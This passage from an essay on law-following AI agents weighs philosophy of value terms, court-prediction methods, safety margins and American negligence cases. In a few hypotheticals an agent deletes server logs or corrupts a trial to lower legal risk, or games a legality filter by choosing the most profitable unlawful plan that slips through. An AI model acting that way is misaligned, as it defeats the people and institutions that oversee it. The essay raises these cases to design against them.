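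*Shapelessness and the Thick* (Roberts 2011) uses the example of tact. Someone can be tactful by slipping out of a conversation unnoticed, or by staying and drawing attention to themselves. Interrupting a speaker may be impolite but tactful if it saves the speaker from a blunder. On McDowell's view, an evaluative feature unites these acts, and people can pick it out only if they grasp the point of tact. Philosophers call words like "tactful" shapeless, meaning that the things they apply to share no unifying feature that can be stated in non-evaluative terms.

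McDowell could still accept that facts determine values. If one technician was careful and another was not, there must be some factual difference between what they did, such as the length of the test or the number of patients at risk. He denied only that this dependence on facts lets anyone sort all careful acts from careless ones in factual terms, however many examples they have.

This would be a serious problem for an agent whose precedents recorded only testing times, machines and injuries. The agent might find a formula that fits every past decision and still fail on the next case, because acting fast, which shows care during an attack, is hasty on a quiet night. Since "reasonable" is so thin, almost anything people care about could matter in some case, including a dying patient's chance to call her family before the hospital's phones go down. If McDowell is right, the agent needs to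 understand a very wide range of human concerns.

Roberts notes that McDowell offers no proof that value words are shapeless, and she describes an analysis that avoids his conclusion. "Tactful" might mean that an act is good because of certain features connected with other people's feelings, without the word's meaning specifying which features. Tactful acts could then fit a complete factual pattern even though no speaker could state it. On this analysis, an outsider would be very unlikely to find the pattern but could in principle, and a computer that can read every published judgment might have a better chance.

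### Learning from a finite number of examples

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, emphasize how closely moral judgments respond to facts. For example, someone hears that a friend broke a promise and thinks it was wrong. They then learn that breaking it saved a life, and decide it was right. When they learn that many more people died as a result, they think it was wrong again.

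Jackson, Pettit and Smith's main argument against shapelessness starts from how people learn moral words. People learn "right" and "wrong" from a finite number of examples and then apply the words to new cases in ways that others can follow. If right acts shared no factual pattern, learners could not extend the word from the examples to new cases. Since people do learn these words, there must be such a pattern.

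The pattern in how people apply "reasonable" doesn't have to be short or easy to state for an AI system to learn it. Most English speakers can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks. A system with enough examples might learn to apply "reasonable" in the same way.

A defender of McDowell can answer that learners extend a value term to new cases by recognizing a similarity in value rather than in fact. A child who learns "kind" already knows what it is like to be hurt and comforted, and the examples may teach her the word only because she has those concerns. In *Shapelessness and predication*, Tsu examines Jackson, Pettit and Smith's case against shapelessness and finds no compelling argument in it.

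But people are finite too, so when a juror decides from the facts that the testing was careless, she does it by some finite process that another system could in principle reproduce. To do so on new facts, the system would probably need to represent what jurors care about. Jackson, Pettit and Smith could then be right that the pattern is learnable, even if McDowell is also right that nobody learns it without understanding the concerns behind the word.

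In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen argues that general factors, not specific to values, can explain why no factual description seems to fully capture value words. One likely factor is context. How offensive a remark must be to count as rude may depend on the setting. The height at which a person counts as tall also depends on context, yet people can learn "tall" without a moral education. If context explains most of the difficulty with "reasonable", an agent may need many examples to learn the term, but no special access to values.

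McDowell's outsider also has much less to work with than a language model. The outsider sees only the facts of each case and whether the insiders applied the word. A model's training text includes insiders arguing about what is careful, cruel or fair, and judges explaining their decisions in the same terms. McDowell also left open that a factual equivalent of a value word could be learned by relying on mastery of the value word. His argument therefore doesn't show that a model must fail on new facts, and researchers can test whether models do fail by comparing their judgments of reasonableness with people's.

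### Forecasting, understanding and endorsing

The philosophers' arguments concern three different abilities:

- Forecasting a verdict means saying correctly what a court or jury would decide.
- Understanding a verdict as a participant means seeing why people who accept the standard would reach it, well enough to argue a new case in their terms.
- Endorsing a verdict means accepting the values behind it as one's own reasons for acting.

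Hart described an observer who watches a traffic light and learns that when it turns red, the cars will probably stop, much as clouds mean that it will probably rain. The observer can predict what drivers will do but never learns that they treat the red light as a reason to stop. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes defined law as prophecies of what courts will do, and on that view the ability to predict would be enough to know the law.

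The open texture that Waismann and Hart describe makes some verdicts hard to forecast, but a forecaster could still study how judges tend to choose. Their work therefore doesn't show that an agent needs more than forecasting. Fuller's examples show that applying a rule takes some participant understanding, because one has to know what the rule is for, but not that one has to approve of it.

Dworkin's theory is the most demanding. His judge has to ask which principle really is fairest, and can't answer by reporting what other people believe. If Dworkin is right, deciding hard cases correctly takes moral convictions as well as participant understanding. Even this isn't quite endorsement, because a corrupt judge could work out the right answer and then take a bribe to rule the other way. Raz's examples show that people can state what a norm requires without endorsing it.

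If McDowell's argument is sound, even forecasting requires participant understanding once the facts are new enough. Croom goes further, writing that mastering moral concepts requires a moral upbringing and sharing the community's outlook. But the outsider in McDowell's argument hasn't even tried to make sense of what insiders admire. Bernard Williams, who drew on that argument, thought an insightful observer could anticipate how a community would use a value-laden word by imagining its point, without sharing the community's values. For example, an atheist historian can learn to judge what a sixteenth-century bishop would have condemned as blasphemy.

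If Jackson, Pettit and Smith's reply is sound, a system could in principle predict verdicts from a factual pattern alone. The reply doesn't show how many examples the system would need, or whether it could find the pattern without coming to understand people's concerns.

McDowell's argument therefore supports the same-problem claim when it is read as a claim about understanding, at least for new facts. It gives less support to Hernandez Delgado's conclusion that following the spirit of the law turns back into value alignment, because a law-following agent could understand why a jury would want the patients protected and still protect them only because the law requires it.

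## Predicting the court and keeping a safety margin

An agent that could forecast verdicts might not have to decide for itself what is reasonable, because it could do what it expects a court to accept. Where its forecasts were imprecise, it could take more care than a court was likely to demand, so that small errors wouldn't matter. If these two methods work well enough together, the narrower-problem claim is right in practice, whatever philosophers conclude about the meaning of "reasonable".

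### Law as prediction

Holmes made the classic case for treating law as prediction in *The Path of the Law* (1897). He argued that people pay lawyers to learn when the state might use its power against them. He advised anyone who wants to see the law clearly to view it as a "bad man" would, someone who cares nothing for ethics but wants to keep his money and stay out of jail. For this man, a legal duty is only a prediction that a court will make him suffer if he does certain things.

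Holmes thought people could master these predictions in a reasonable time. A lawyer describing a contract dispute doesn't mention that the client wore a white hat, because the hat won't affect the ruling. Holmes also thought that a single generation's court reports restate nearly all of a jurisdiction's law. If so, an agent would need to learn which facts change courts' decisions, and it could do so from the reports.

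Later in the same essay, Holmes denied that judges reach their results by logic alone. He wrote that they also judge, perhaps unconsciously, which of several competing policies matters more. For example, a court can always read an unstated condition into a contract, and it does so because of some belief about what the community does or what would be good policy. Anyone forecasting such a decision therefore has to forecast the judge's values too. In a new kind of case, this may be the only way to tell which facts are irrelevant, like the white hat. The fact that software rather than a technician tested an update might be irrelevant, or it might decide the case.

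An agent can use forecasts of court rulings without accepting Holmes's view that law consists of such forecasts. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly note that prediction may be a sensible way to act under legal uncertainty even if Holmes was wrong about what law is. Luban (1997), in *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer*, argues that Holmes's fondness for radical rhetoric led him to overstate his conclusions. Another common objection is that a judge on the highest court can't find out what the law requires by predicting their own ruling, but an agent isn't in that position.

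### Which court to predict

A law-following agent has to predict how an honest court would rule if it knew all the facts. The bad man would also want to know whether anyone will find out, and an agent that shared this concern would be one of the AI henchmen that O'Keefe and colleagues warn about.

The fourth question in O'Keefe and colleagues' research agenda is how an agent should decide whether an action is likely to be illegal. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict a court's decision than to rely on its own reading of the law, because prediction ties its conduct to a human institution with the authority to interpret the law. They worry that an agent relying on its own reading might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them, which could threaten the stability of the legal order.

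They add that the agent must ignore its own power to corrupt the result by bribing a judge, intimidating jurors, hiding evidence, lying under oath or persuading the president to grant a pardon. All of these could change what happens in court without making the conduct any more legal. In the hospital example, the agent probably maintains the server logs. If it forecast the verdict of a real trial, deleting the logs would seem to reduce the legal risk of a careless update. Developers would need to have it forecast the verdict of a court that has read the logs.

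O'Keefe and colleagues point out that many rules binding the executive branch of the US government are unlikely ever to come up in a lawsuit. This is a serious gap in court prediction, because they think the case for law-following AI is strongest in government. An agent could still imagine a court hearing a dispute about such a rule, but with few or no rulings to learn from, it would mostly have to reason about the law itself.

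Forecasting could also give individual judges a lot of power. If all law-following agents took their interpretation of the law from the courts, a single district judge might change the behaviour of every one of them. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending disputes about the law governing such agents to a panel of district judges chosen at random from around the country.

### Judges who forecast other judges

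American federal judges already make such forecasts. Since the Supreme Court decided *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* in 1938, they have had to apply state law in disputes between citizens of different states. When a state's highest court hasn't clearly settled a point, the federal judge predicts how that court would rule, which lawyers call an "Erie guess". O'Keefe and colleagues use it as a model because it has suitable limits. For example, a federal judge shouldn't base the guess on a state judge with the deciding vote being easy to bribe.

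Clerkin (2021), in *Predicated Predictions*, collected 97 cases in which a federal court predicted that a state's highest court would abandon its own precedent. Such predictions are unusually hard to make. The state courts that later ruled on them took almost eight years on average, whether they confirmed or rejected them. Texas confirmed one within the same year, while Vermont took 25 years to confirm another. Some predictions will never be tested. For example, a federal court predicted that Kentucky's highest court would reinterpret a statute, but the legislature repealed the statute three years later.

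A prediction may have been poor even if a later ruling matches it. In 1973 a federal judge in Ohio predicted that the state would stop letting railroads avoid liability under certain safety statutes by blaming the victim's carelessness. An appeal court disagreed. Ten years later the Ohio Supreme Court dropped that defence throughout the state's law, but because of new legislation. Clerkin concludes that nobody can know how the court would have ruled before the legislation.

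An AI forecaster would have the same trouble getting feedback. Developers can test it on old cases with the outcomes hidden, but they might wait years for rulings on new kinds of conduct. The records they train it on also have gaps. In their workshop report, O'Keefe and colleagues cite research finding that judges often deliberately leave some of their reasoning out of their opinions. They also say that predicting judgments is not enough, since explanations play a crucial role in law. Without an explanation, it would be hard to tell whether an agent had honestly tried to follow the law or had found an excuse.

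According to the State Bar of Wisconsin (2025), some federal judges admit that federal courts haven't been good at Erie guesses. *Making State Law in Federal Court* argues that telling judges to predict the state court's decision is unhelpful, and that they must use their own independent judgment on unsettled questions. If so, even experienced lawyers with every relevant precedent in front of them can't always replace judgment with prediction. This only partly supports the same-problem claim for unsettled questions, because a judge's independent view of state law draws on much besides general morality.

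### Choosing among the plans that pass

A forecaster could serve as one of the filters Kolt and colleagues describe, which check whether a proposed action would break the law. But even if the forecaster is very good, its accuracy can be a poor guide to how often the agent breaks the law.

Suppose the hospital's agent draws up 1,000 plans for a month of updates, and 100 of them are unlawful because they put patients at unreasonable risk. The forecaster catches 95 of these and, to keep the arithmetic simple, never rejects a lawful plan, so it is right about 995 of the 1,000 plans. Of the 905 remaining plans, 5 are unlawful, so an agent that picked one at random would break the law about once in 181 tries.

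But suppose the unlawful plans are the most profitable because they skip the tests. An agent that picks the most profitable remaining plan will then always choose one of the five unlawful plans that got through, and so break the law.

A better forecaster helps less than one might expect, because if it catches 99 of the 100 unlawful plans, the agent picks the one it missed. A forecaster with an independent 95% chance of catching each plan will catch all 100 less than 1% of the time. At 99%, it will catch them all about 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, about 90% of the time.

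This example is extreme, because many lawful plans are more profitable than many unlawful ones. Still, carelessness often saves money, which is one reason negligence law exists. An agent that can think of more plans will also tend to find more that the forecaster wrongly predicts are lawful.

A second check on the winning plan would help, but perhaps not enough. Suppose another forecaster also catches 95% of unlawful plans, and its errors are unrelated to the first forecaster's. If the agent moves on to the next most profitable plan after each rejection, it can try all five unlawful plans, and the chance that one gets through is 23%. If it stops and asks a person after the first rejection, the chance is 5%. Two forecasters trained on the same judgments would probably make some of the same mistakes, so the real chances would be higher.

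A better approach would be to change how the agent chooses plans. Developers could make it count the risk of illegality against each plan, or make it search less hard for the cheapest one. An agent sincerely trying not to be negligent would also be suspicious of a surprisingly cheap plan. That suspicion depends partly on the agent's disposition, but the agent would also need to know what the missing tests were for.

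### How much extra care is enough

An agent that can't predict exactly where a court will set the standard could leave a wide safety margin, but legal uncertainty alone doesn't make people do this. In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), Calfee and Craswell modelled a profit-maximizing firm that knows only roughly what standard a court will apply. They followed it with *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* in 1986.

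They found that uncertainty has two opposite effects. A careless firm might escape liability, so it gains less from being careful than society does, which encourages too little care. But extra care also lowers the chance that a court will hold the firm liable, and because a liable firm may have to pay for the whole accident, this encourages too much care.

In their notation, *x* is the risk the firm takes, *L(x)* is the expected harm, and *F(x)* is the chance that a court will find the risk excessive. At the level of risk that is best for society, *x\**, the firm's gain from taking slightly more risk is

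[1 − *F(x\*)*] *L′(x\*)* − *F′(x\*)* *L(x\*)*

where the prime marks mean "rate of increase". If the result is positive, the firm takes too much risk, and if it is negative, the firm takes too little.

In the software update example, suppose the testing time that juries demand follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, centred on 10 hours. Each hour of testing costs the contractor $1,000. Around the ten-hour mark, each hour reduces the expected harm from a crash by the same amount, from $5,000 after nine hours to $4,000 after ten and $3,000 after eleven. Ten hours is therefore about right for society. Half of all juries would still find the contractor liable at that point, so the contractor expects to pay $2,000 in damages.

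If the standard deviation, which measures how widely juries differ, is 2 hours, an eleventh hour of testing cuts the chance of liability to 31% and the expected payment to about $930. That hour costs the contractor $1,000 and saves it about $1,070, so it tests for longer than ten hours. If the standard deviation is 5 hours, the tenth hour saves only about $900 for the same $1,000, so the contractor stops before ten hours. Juries are as likely to demand too much as too little in both cases, but these errors don't cancel out, as Calfee and Craswell also show. They also find that a firm that dislikes risk will take more care, and that a firm that pays only for the extra harm its carelessness caused will take too little.

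The contractor here behaves like Holmes's bad man and treats damages as a price. A law-following agent would instead decide how sure it wanted to be of meeting the standard, then work out how long to test. To be 95% sure, it has to go 1.645 standard deviations above the average, which is about 13.3 hours if the standard deviation is 2 hours and about 18.2 if it is 5. St. Jules's limit of 1 in 10,000 would require about 17.4 and 28.6 hours respectively, if the bell curve is accurate so far from its centre.

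Some of this uncertainty comes from real disagreement between juries, which no agent can remove. The rest comes from the agent's ignorance of what juries want. Suppose that juries differ among themselves by a standard deviation of 2 hours, and that the agent's ignorance raises the total standard deviation to 5 hours. An agent that understood juries perfectly would test for 13.3 hours, while this agent tests for 18.2. It obeys the law just as reliably but takes almost five hours longer. So when extra care is always lawful, a weak grasp of values makes an agent slower but no more likely to be negligent, which supports the narrower-problem claim.

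The agent does need an accurate estimate of its own uncertainty. If it estimates the standard deviation at 2 hours when it is really 5, it will stop at 13.3 hours, and about one jury in four will find that too short. It is most likely to make this mistake with new kinds of facts, where it has no earlier verdicts to check its estimate against.

Better forecasts might also tempt people to keep a smaller safety margin. *Probabilistic Compliance* argues that lower uncertainty tends to increase compliance, but that the market for legal advice tends to reduce it over time. AI forecasters could have both effects, since they might reduce uncertainty and also make legal advice very cheap.

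### When no side is safe

A safety margin works only if extra care is never itself illegal. Here it could be, because the update closes a security hole and a jury could also find the contractor negligent for installing it too late. Suppose the latest time juries would accept is centred on 16 hours, with a standard deviation of 2. The agent must install the update within 12.7 hours to be 95% sure of not being late, but must wait at least 13.3 hours to be 95% sure of having tested enough. The best compromise is 13 hours, which leaves about a 7% risk of each error. If both standard deviations are 5, each risk is about 27%.

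Real juries would probably weigh the risk of a crash and the risk of a break-in together instead of setting a separate limit for each. This doesn't make the agent's task easier. When an attack begins, juries will expect the fix sooner and forgive a shorter test, and to estimate by how much, the agent must weigh the two risks as the jury would.

Sometimes the agent can avoid the choice, for example by disconnecting the exposed machines while it tests or by installing the update on a few of them first. But disconnecting a machine could delay a patient's blood results, so the agent has to weigh that option too.

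In their workshop report, O'Keefe and colleagues describe this problem in war. An autonomous weapon that fires too readily will harm civilians, but one that is too cautious may fail to engage a lawful target and endanger the soldiers relying on it. The law requires weighing civilian harm against military advantage, and they quote the view that this advantage can't be calculated in the abstract. Duties like these are the best evidence for the same-problem claim in this area, because an agent can't make up for poor judgment by being cautious.

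### How strictly to obey and when to ask

Some risk always remains, so developers have to decide how much an agent may take. The seventh question on O'Keefe and colleagues' agenda is when an agent should be able to take actions that it predicts may be unlawful. They think it should probably sometimes be able to, at least for some laws. It can be hard to predict how a law applies, nobody expects people to obey every law perfectly, and legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. They also consider some laws, such as those against murder, far more important than others, such as those against jaywalking, so the acceptable risk could vary with the law.

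The workshop report adds that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. Automatic compliance could also give force to rules that officials rarely enforce and legislators never meant to be applied so aggressively.

Kolt and colleagues list the level of assurance as a design choice between probabilistic specifications and formal guarantees. For a legal standard, a formal guarantee can cover only part of the problem. Developers might prove that the agent will never test for less than 13.3 hours, but they can't prove that a jury will consider that enough testing.

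A risk that seems low for one decision may be too high across many. An agent that installs 1,000 updates a year, and is 95% sure each time that it is meeting the legal standard, should expect to fall short about 50 times. If its estimate of what juries want is wrong, it could fall short far more often, and so could every other copy of the agent.

When the risk is too high, the agent can ask a person. In their 2025 article, O'Keefe and colleagues expect that future agents will be able to consult lawyers in hard cases. But they warn that consulting one on every legal question would make an agent much less efficient, and law-following AI much less attractive. If a lawyer needs half an hour for each question, 100 questions take more than a working week. The agent also has to choose whom to ask. The contractor who wants to skip the tests has an interest in the answer, and an independent lawyer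 can usually offer only another forecast of what a court would decide. Many American states let federal judges put an unsettled question directly to the state's highest court, but a contractor's agent can't do this before it installs an update.

Asking also takes time, and during an attack the hospital's servers remain exposed while the agent waits for a reply. And the agent will ask only when it notices that it is unsure. In the example of the 1,000 plans, the forecaster classified the five dangerous ones as lawful, so an agent relying on it would have had no reason to ask about them.

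## Reasonable care in the courts: attempts to turn it into rules

An agent would need fewer forecasts and smaller safety margins if courts had already turned reasonable care into detailed rules. Holmes expected them to do so. In *The Common Law* (1881), he argued that judges should at first leave a given kind of conduct to juries, learn from the verdicts what people consider blameworthy, and eventually state a rule. *Juries, Social Norms, and Civil Justice* (Solomon 2014) recounts his view that a judge who sent every negligence question to a jury would be implying that courts learn nothing from experience. If Holmes was right, the values behind the standard gradually become precedents that an agent can look up, as the narrower-problem claim requires. Negligence is a good test because it has produced more case law than any other legal standard.

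### Holmes at the railway crossing

Holmes got the chance to make such a rule 46 years later, as a justice of the US Supreme Court. In 1924 Nathan Goodman drove a truck onto a railway crossing in southern Ohio, where a train going at least 60 miles an hour hit and killed him. A building beside the line had blocked his view until he was about 20 feet from the first rail. He had slowed to five or six miles an hour but hadn't stopped. His widow sued the railroad and won before a jury. People whose own carelessness had contributed to their injuries usually recovered nothing then, so the railroad argued that Goodman had been careless.

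In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Baltimore & Ohio R.R. v. Goodman* (1927), Holmes overturned the verdict. He wrote that a driver who can't otherwise be sure whether a train is dangerously near must stop and get out of the vehicle, although drivers would seldom have to do more than stop and look. He conceded that juries generally decide questions of due care, but he thought that when a standard of conduct is clear, courts should lay it down "once for all".

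Much of this was sensible. In 1912 the U.S. Supreme Court had held that travellers must use their eyes and ears at a crossing, and that the jury should generally decide whether they had been careful enough. Solomon explains that stopping could be risky with a horse, because it might not start again before a train came. A truck driver could stop and start easily. New technology had changed what a careful person would do, and several states had passed laws requiring drivers to stop. Requiring drivers to get out as well demanded much more of them, and Holmes didn't need to mention it, since Goodman hadn't even stopped.

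### The facts that broke the rule

John Pokora, an ice dealer, stopped his truck before crossing a set of four tracks in Springfield, Illinois, with a line of cars behind him. Boxcars standing on the first track hid the main line beyond it. He looked, listened, heard no bell or whistle, and drove on, still listening. A passenger train hit him on the second track. The two tracks were only eight feet apart, and Pokora sat about five feet behind the front of his truck, so the truck may already have been in the train's path by the time he could see past the boxcars.

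The trial judge ruled for the railroad without letting the jury decide, and the appeal court agreed, with one judge dissenting. Both courts followed *Goodman* because Pokora hadn't got out of his truck to look. A forecaster relying on that precedent would have predicted this result, and a driver trying to follow the law would have got out.

In *Pokora v. Wabash* (1934), the U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back for a jury to decide. Benjamin Cardozo, who had taken Holmes's seat, pointed out that drivers rarely get out to look at crossings, and that doing so is often useless. A train at 30 miles an hour covers a quarter of a mile in 30 seconds, so one that was out of sight when the driver looked could arrive just as he drove onto the track. Pokora also had no good place to leave his truck. The boxcars might roll into it if he left it on the first track, and if he parked at the side of the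 street, the walk back would take so long that what he had seen would be out of date.

Cardozo accepted that Goodman had deserved to lose, because the train was plainly visible to him for about 18 feet. (At Goodman's speed, that gave him a little over two seconds.) But Cardozo limited the rule about getting out of the vehicle. He wrote that courts take their standards of careful conduct from "the facts of life" and should be especially cautious about making rules where people have no customary practice. He also thought it unwise and unfair to judge extraordinary situations by tests that suit ordinary ones.

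Holmes understood what was at stake at a railway crossing but was wrong about whether getting out to look would help. An agent that knew the rule's purpose and could work out how far a train travels in 30 seconds might have noticed the problem without any special moral insight. *Pokora* therefore supports the claim that rules fail on unforeseen facts more than the claim that applying them takes a full grasp of human values.

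### How much one bad rule proves

Many lawyers have drawn a larger lesson from the case. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, concludes that negligence law has accepted an "ethics of particularism", which casts doubt on general rules and requires judging each case on its circumstances. Solomon notes that the *Restatement* cites the moral philosopher Jonathan Dancy, a leading critic of moral principles. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argued against much the same position.

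Solomon thinks *Pokora* proves much less, because the rule requiring drivers to get out of the car was a bad one that many state courts had already refused to adopt. By 1934 lawyers also disliked a doctrine that left careless victims with nothing, the public distrusted big companies after the crash of 1929, and federal judges were growing uneasy about making law on matters that belonged to the states. Cardozo himself often ruled that conduct was reasonable or unreasonable without leaving it to a jury. Richard Nixon, then a law student, observed in 1936 that Cardozo had objected to one rule and not to rules in general.

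Other areas of law support this reading. The US Constitution forbids "unreasonable" searches, and the Supreme Court has developed fairly definite rules about what police may do, even though encounters with the police vary about as much as car accidents. Negligence law therefore seems to have few rules partly because American courts prefer to let juries decide what is reasonable. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to write rules for AI agents, but an agent that has to follow current negligence law still has few rules to rely on.

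Even the better railroad crossing rules had exceptions that required applying the standard of reasonable care. In *Scott v. St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway Company* (1906), the Arkansas Supreme Court treated failing to look and listen as automatic negligence, unless an ordinarily prudent person might not have expected a train at that moment, in which case the jury decided. An agent could usually follow this rule, but to recognize the exception it would need to know what prudent people expect. This requirement is fairly modest, because whether a train is likely to come is mostly a question of fact.

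### The Hand formula

In a case about a sunken barge, Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, suggested a way to decide which precautions people owe each other. In January 1944, a row of barges broke loose in New York harbour. One of them, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in its hull. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking because its attendant had gone ashore the day before. It sank with its cargo of flour, and the court had to decide whether the barge's owner should bear part of the loss for leaving it unattended.

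In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reviewed more than a dozen earlier decisions about absent attendants, the oldest from 1843. One court had held a boat at fault because its attendant went ashore for breakfast. Another had found a barge not at fault even though its attendant was away on his own business from 9 a.m. to 1:30 p.m. Hand concluded that the cases contained no general rule. An AI system that sorted them by length of absence would have learned the wrong rule, because the boat in the breakfast case was at fault for a different reason: its attendant should have known that dockworkers were likely to untie it.

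Hand said that the owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability that the barge would break away (*P*), the gravity of the resulting injury (*L*) and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). The owner is liable for leaving out a precaution if

*B* < *PL*

In *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs*, Jaeger describes the modern version of the formula, in which *P* is the increase in the probability of harm when someone leaves out the precaution.

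Suppose the hospital's agent is considering an hour of testing. The hour costs $500 in a technician's time and gives attackers an extra 1-in-1,000 chance to steal patient records, which the agent counts as a $1 million loss. The burden is $500 + $1,000 = $1,500. Testing cuts the chance of a crash by two percentage points. A crash would cost the hospital $40,000 in disruption and carry a 1-in-200 chance of killing a patient. If the agent counts a death as a $4 million loss, then *L* is $40,000 + $20,000 = $60,000, and *PL* is 2% of that, or $1,200. The burden is greater than *PL*, so the contractor isn't required to run the test.

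But if the agent values a death at $12 million, *L* rises to $100,000 and *PL* to $2,000, and the contractor does owe the test. The contractor also owes it if the agent keeps the lower value for a death but halves the value of the stolen records, because the burden falls to $1,000. The answer in this example therefore depends on the values of a life and of medical privacy. These aren't facts of the same kind as the probabilities, which are factual but hard to estimate, or the market price of the technician's time. An agent could take the values from past damages awards instead of relying on its own moral views, but it would still have to decide which awards were comparable.

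Choosing to use the formula is partly a value judgment. Jaeger contrasts the economic view, on which carelessness means failing to take precautions that are worth their cost, with views derived from Immanuel Kant, on which people act unreasonably when they impose a significant risk on others without their consent. On the strictest Kantian view, the burden doesn't matter, and the only question is whether the example's extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death is significant. Judges haven't imposed the economic view on juries, and Jaeger's experiments suggest that lay people don't simply apply the formula.

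Hand himself put no numbers into his formula. He remarked that storms and crowded harbours increase the danger, and that a barge must not become its attendant's "prison". He held only that, in a busy wartime harbour during the short days of January, it was fair to require an attendant on board in daylight working hours, unless he had an excuse. Hand left open whether anyone had to be there at night, though the formula gave later courts an orderly way to think about that question.

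### Copying what everybody else does

An agent could try to avoid such valuations by copying competent people in the same line of work, since their habits already reflect some balance between the burden of precautions and the danger. Courts treat custom as good evidence of reasonable care, but they sometimes find that a customary practice falls short of it.

The best-known example is the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), also by Hand. In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges up the US east coast passed a sheltered anchorage in fair weather, ran into a gale and lost a barge each. Four other tows had taken shelter. A government station broadcast weather forecasts twice a day, but neither tug had a working radio. Only one company on the coast supplied radios to its tugs. Hand still held the tugs responsible, writing that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices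 and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

An agent might have reached the same conclusion, because a suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, it gave warnings that the crew could get in no other way, and some tugs already carried one. Hand added that there was no custom on the point, because other tugs didn't have radios. His famous remarks about overruling a whole trade therefore went further than the case required.

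The Washington Supreme Court went further in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling had been seeing two eye doctors for years about her contact lenses. When one of them first tested the pressure in her eyes, she was 32 and had lost most of her sight to glaucoma. Medical experts on both sides testified that the profession didn't require routine pressure tests for patients under 40, because only about 1 in 25,000 of them has the disease. The doctors won at trial and on the first appeal, but the Supreme Court reversed. Because the test was simple, harmless and fairly cheap, the court held the doctors negligent as a matter of law instead of sending the question back to a jury.

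The court never did the arithmetic. At 1 in 25,000, doctors would have to test about 25,000 young patients to find one case, so the comparison is between 25,000 tests and one person's sight. The court also believed the test was certain to detect glaucoma. But according to *New perspectives on glaucoma screening* (1981), only about one in ten people with raised eye pressure has glaucoma, and pressure tests are justified for screening only alongside tests of the visual field. The burden was therefore higher than the court supposed.

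An agent that weighed costs and benefits accurately might well have sided with the doctors, who lost. The court's reasoning makes more sense as a judgment about fairness, since the court said that the rare young patient was "entitled to the same protection" as patients over 40. Justice Robert Utter agreed with the result but was uneasy about calling the doctors negligent when they had taken every precaution their profession prescribed. He thought the court was in effect imposing strict liability, which makes people pay for harm even when they were careful.

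Washington's legislature later passed a statute on how careful health professionals must be, but in *Gates v. Jensen* (1979) the court held that the rule from Barbara Helling's case survived it. Another statute required the care of a "reasonably prudent" provider, where the older test had referred to the average practitioner. According to LexPlug's summary of a later case, *Harris v. Groth*, the court, in an opinion by Utter, read this wording as adopting the rule.

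### Safety statutes and professional standards

Legislatures have had more success than Holmes in making parts of reasonable care definite. In most American states, someone who breaks a safety statute without an excuse is automatically negligent, a doctrine called negligence per se. A driver who ran a red light can't ask a jury to find this reasonable on balance. An agent therefore has a lot less weighing to do, because the legislature has already done it.

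The doctrine has limits, though, and most depend on the statute's purpose. In the radio case, a federal statute required some ships to carry radio equipment, but Hand didn't apply it because it concerned transmitters for calling for help, not receivers for hearing forecasts. Courts also excuse some breaches. New York law once required pedestrians to walk on the left side of the road, facing the traffic. In *Tedla v. Ellman* (1939), a brother and sister walked on the right because traffic on the other side was much heavier, and a car hit them from behind. New York's highest court refused to hold that they were negligent as a matter of law, reasoning that the legislature couldn't have meant people to obey the rule when doing so was more dangerous.

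Obeying a statute doesn't prove that someone was careful, either. Illinois required trains to sound a bell and whistle for about a quarter of a mile before a crossing. In Pokora's case, Cardozo wrote that a railroad might owe drivers more than this if it knew that something was blocking their view. An agent should therefore treat safety statutes as a minimum, obeying them nearly always and then considering whether the situation calls for more care.

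Professional standards can settle more of what counts as reasonable care. In most malpractice cases, courts compare a doctor with what others in the same field customarily do, and the decision about glaucoma tests is famous partly because it departed from this practice. An agent doing a doctor's work could learn a good deal from guidelines and textbooks. Professional standards have exceptions too. Eye doctors in the 1960s didn't routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, but their standards required a test at any age if the symptoms suggested the disease. Recognizing such symptoms takes medical skill more than moral judgment.

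Engineers and software companies also write industry codes and internal policies. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, surveyed reported American decisions about such documents and found that complying with one is almost never enough to win a case, and that failing to comply is rarely enough to lose it. Courts usually treat the document as evidence, and consider whether it applies to this defendant and this danger and whether it reflects what people knew at the time. The sample was fairly small and left out unreported cases, but the pattern appears in fields from railroads to medical devices, and Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to treat AI codes the same way. So if an industry code recommended four hours of testing for hospital software, an agent that tested for four hours would have a good argument but could still lose.

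### What precedent leaves to the jury

Under the *Restatement*, which Jaeger quotes, judges can decide a question of care themselves only if reasonable minds couldn't differ about it. Judges usually give reasons for these rulings, and higher courts' rulings bind other judges, so an agent can learn more from them than from anything else in the record.

Jury verdicts are much less useful because, as Solomon points out, juries don't explain their decisions and their verdicts don't count as precedents. A hundred juries could consider how long to test a hospital update without adding anything to the law, unless a judge drew a rule from their verdicts, as Holmes wanted. American judges have mostly declined to do this.

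Precedent still settles much for the hospital's agent. It establishes that the contractor has to take reasonable care, and that the likelihood of a crash, the harm it could do and the burden of preventing it are all relevant. Common practice among technicians is evidence of what is reasonable, and breaking a safety statute will usually count as negligence. But precedent doesn't settle how to weigh a possible crash against a possible break-in on a particular night.

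Solomon proposes that courts leave less to the jury by presuming that statutes, customs and market practices show what is reasonable. An agent could adopt similar presumptions now, but it would need to recognize cases where following common practice isn't enough, like that of the tugs without radios. Solomon also reports evidence that judges and juries usually agree, so verdicts are far from random. But two contractors who each tested the same update for an hour on the same night could still get opposite verdicts, and neither verdict would bind the next jury.

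## Good faith and unconscionability in the courts

Reasonable care depends partly on things an engineer can measure, such as the chance that an update will crash a server. Good faith and unconscionability sound much more like moral standards, so if any legal standards require a full grasp of human values, these two should be among them.

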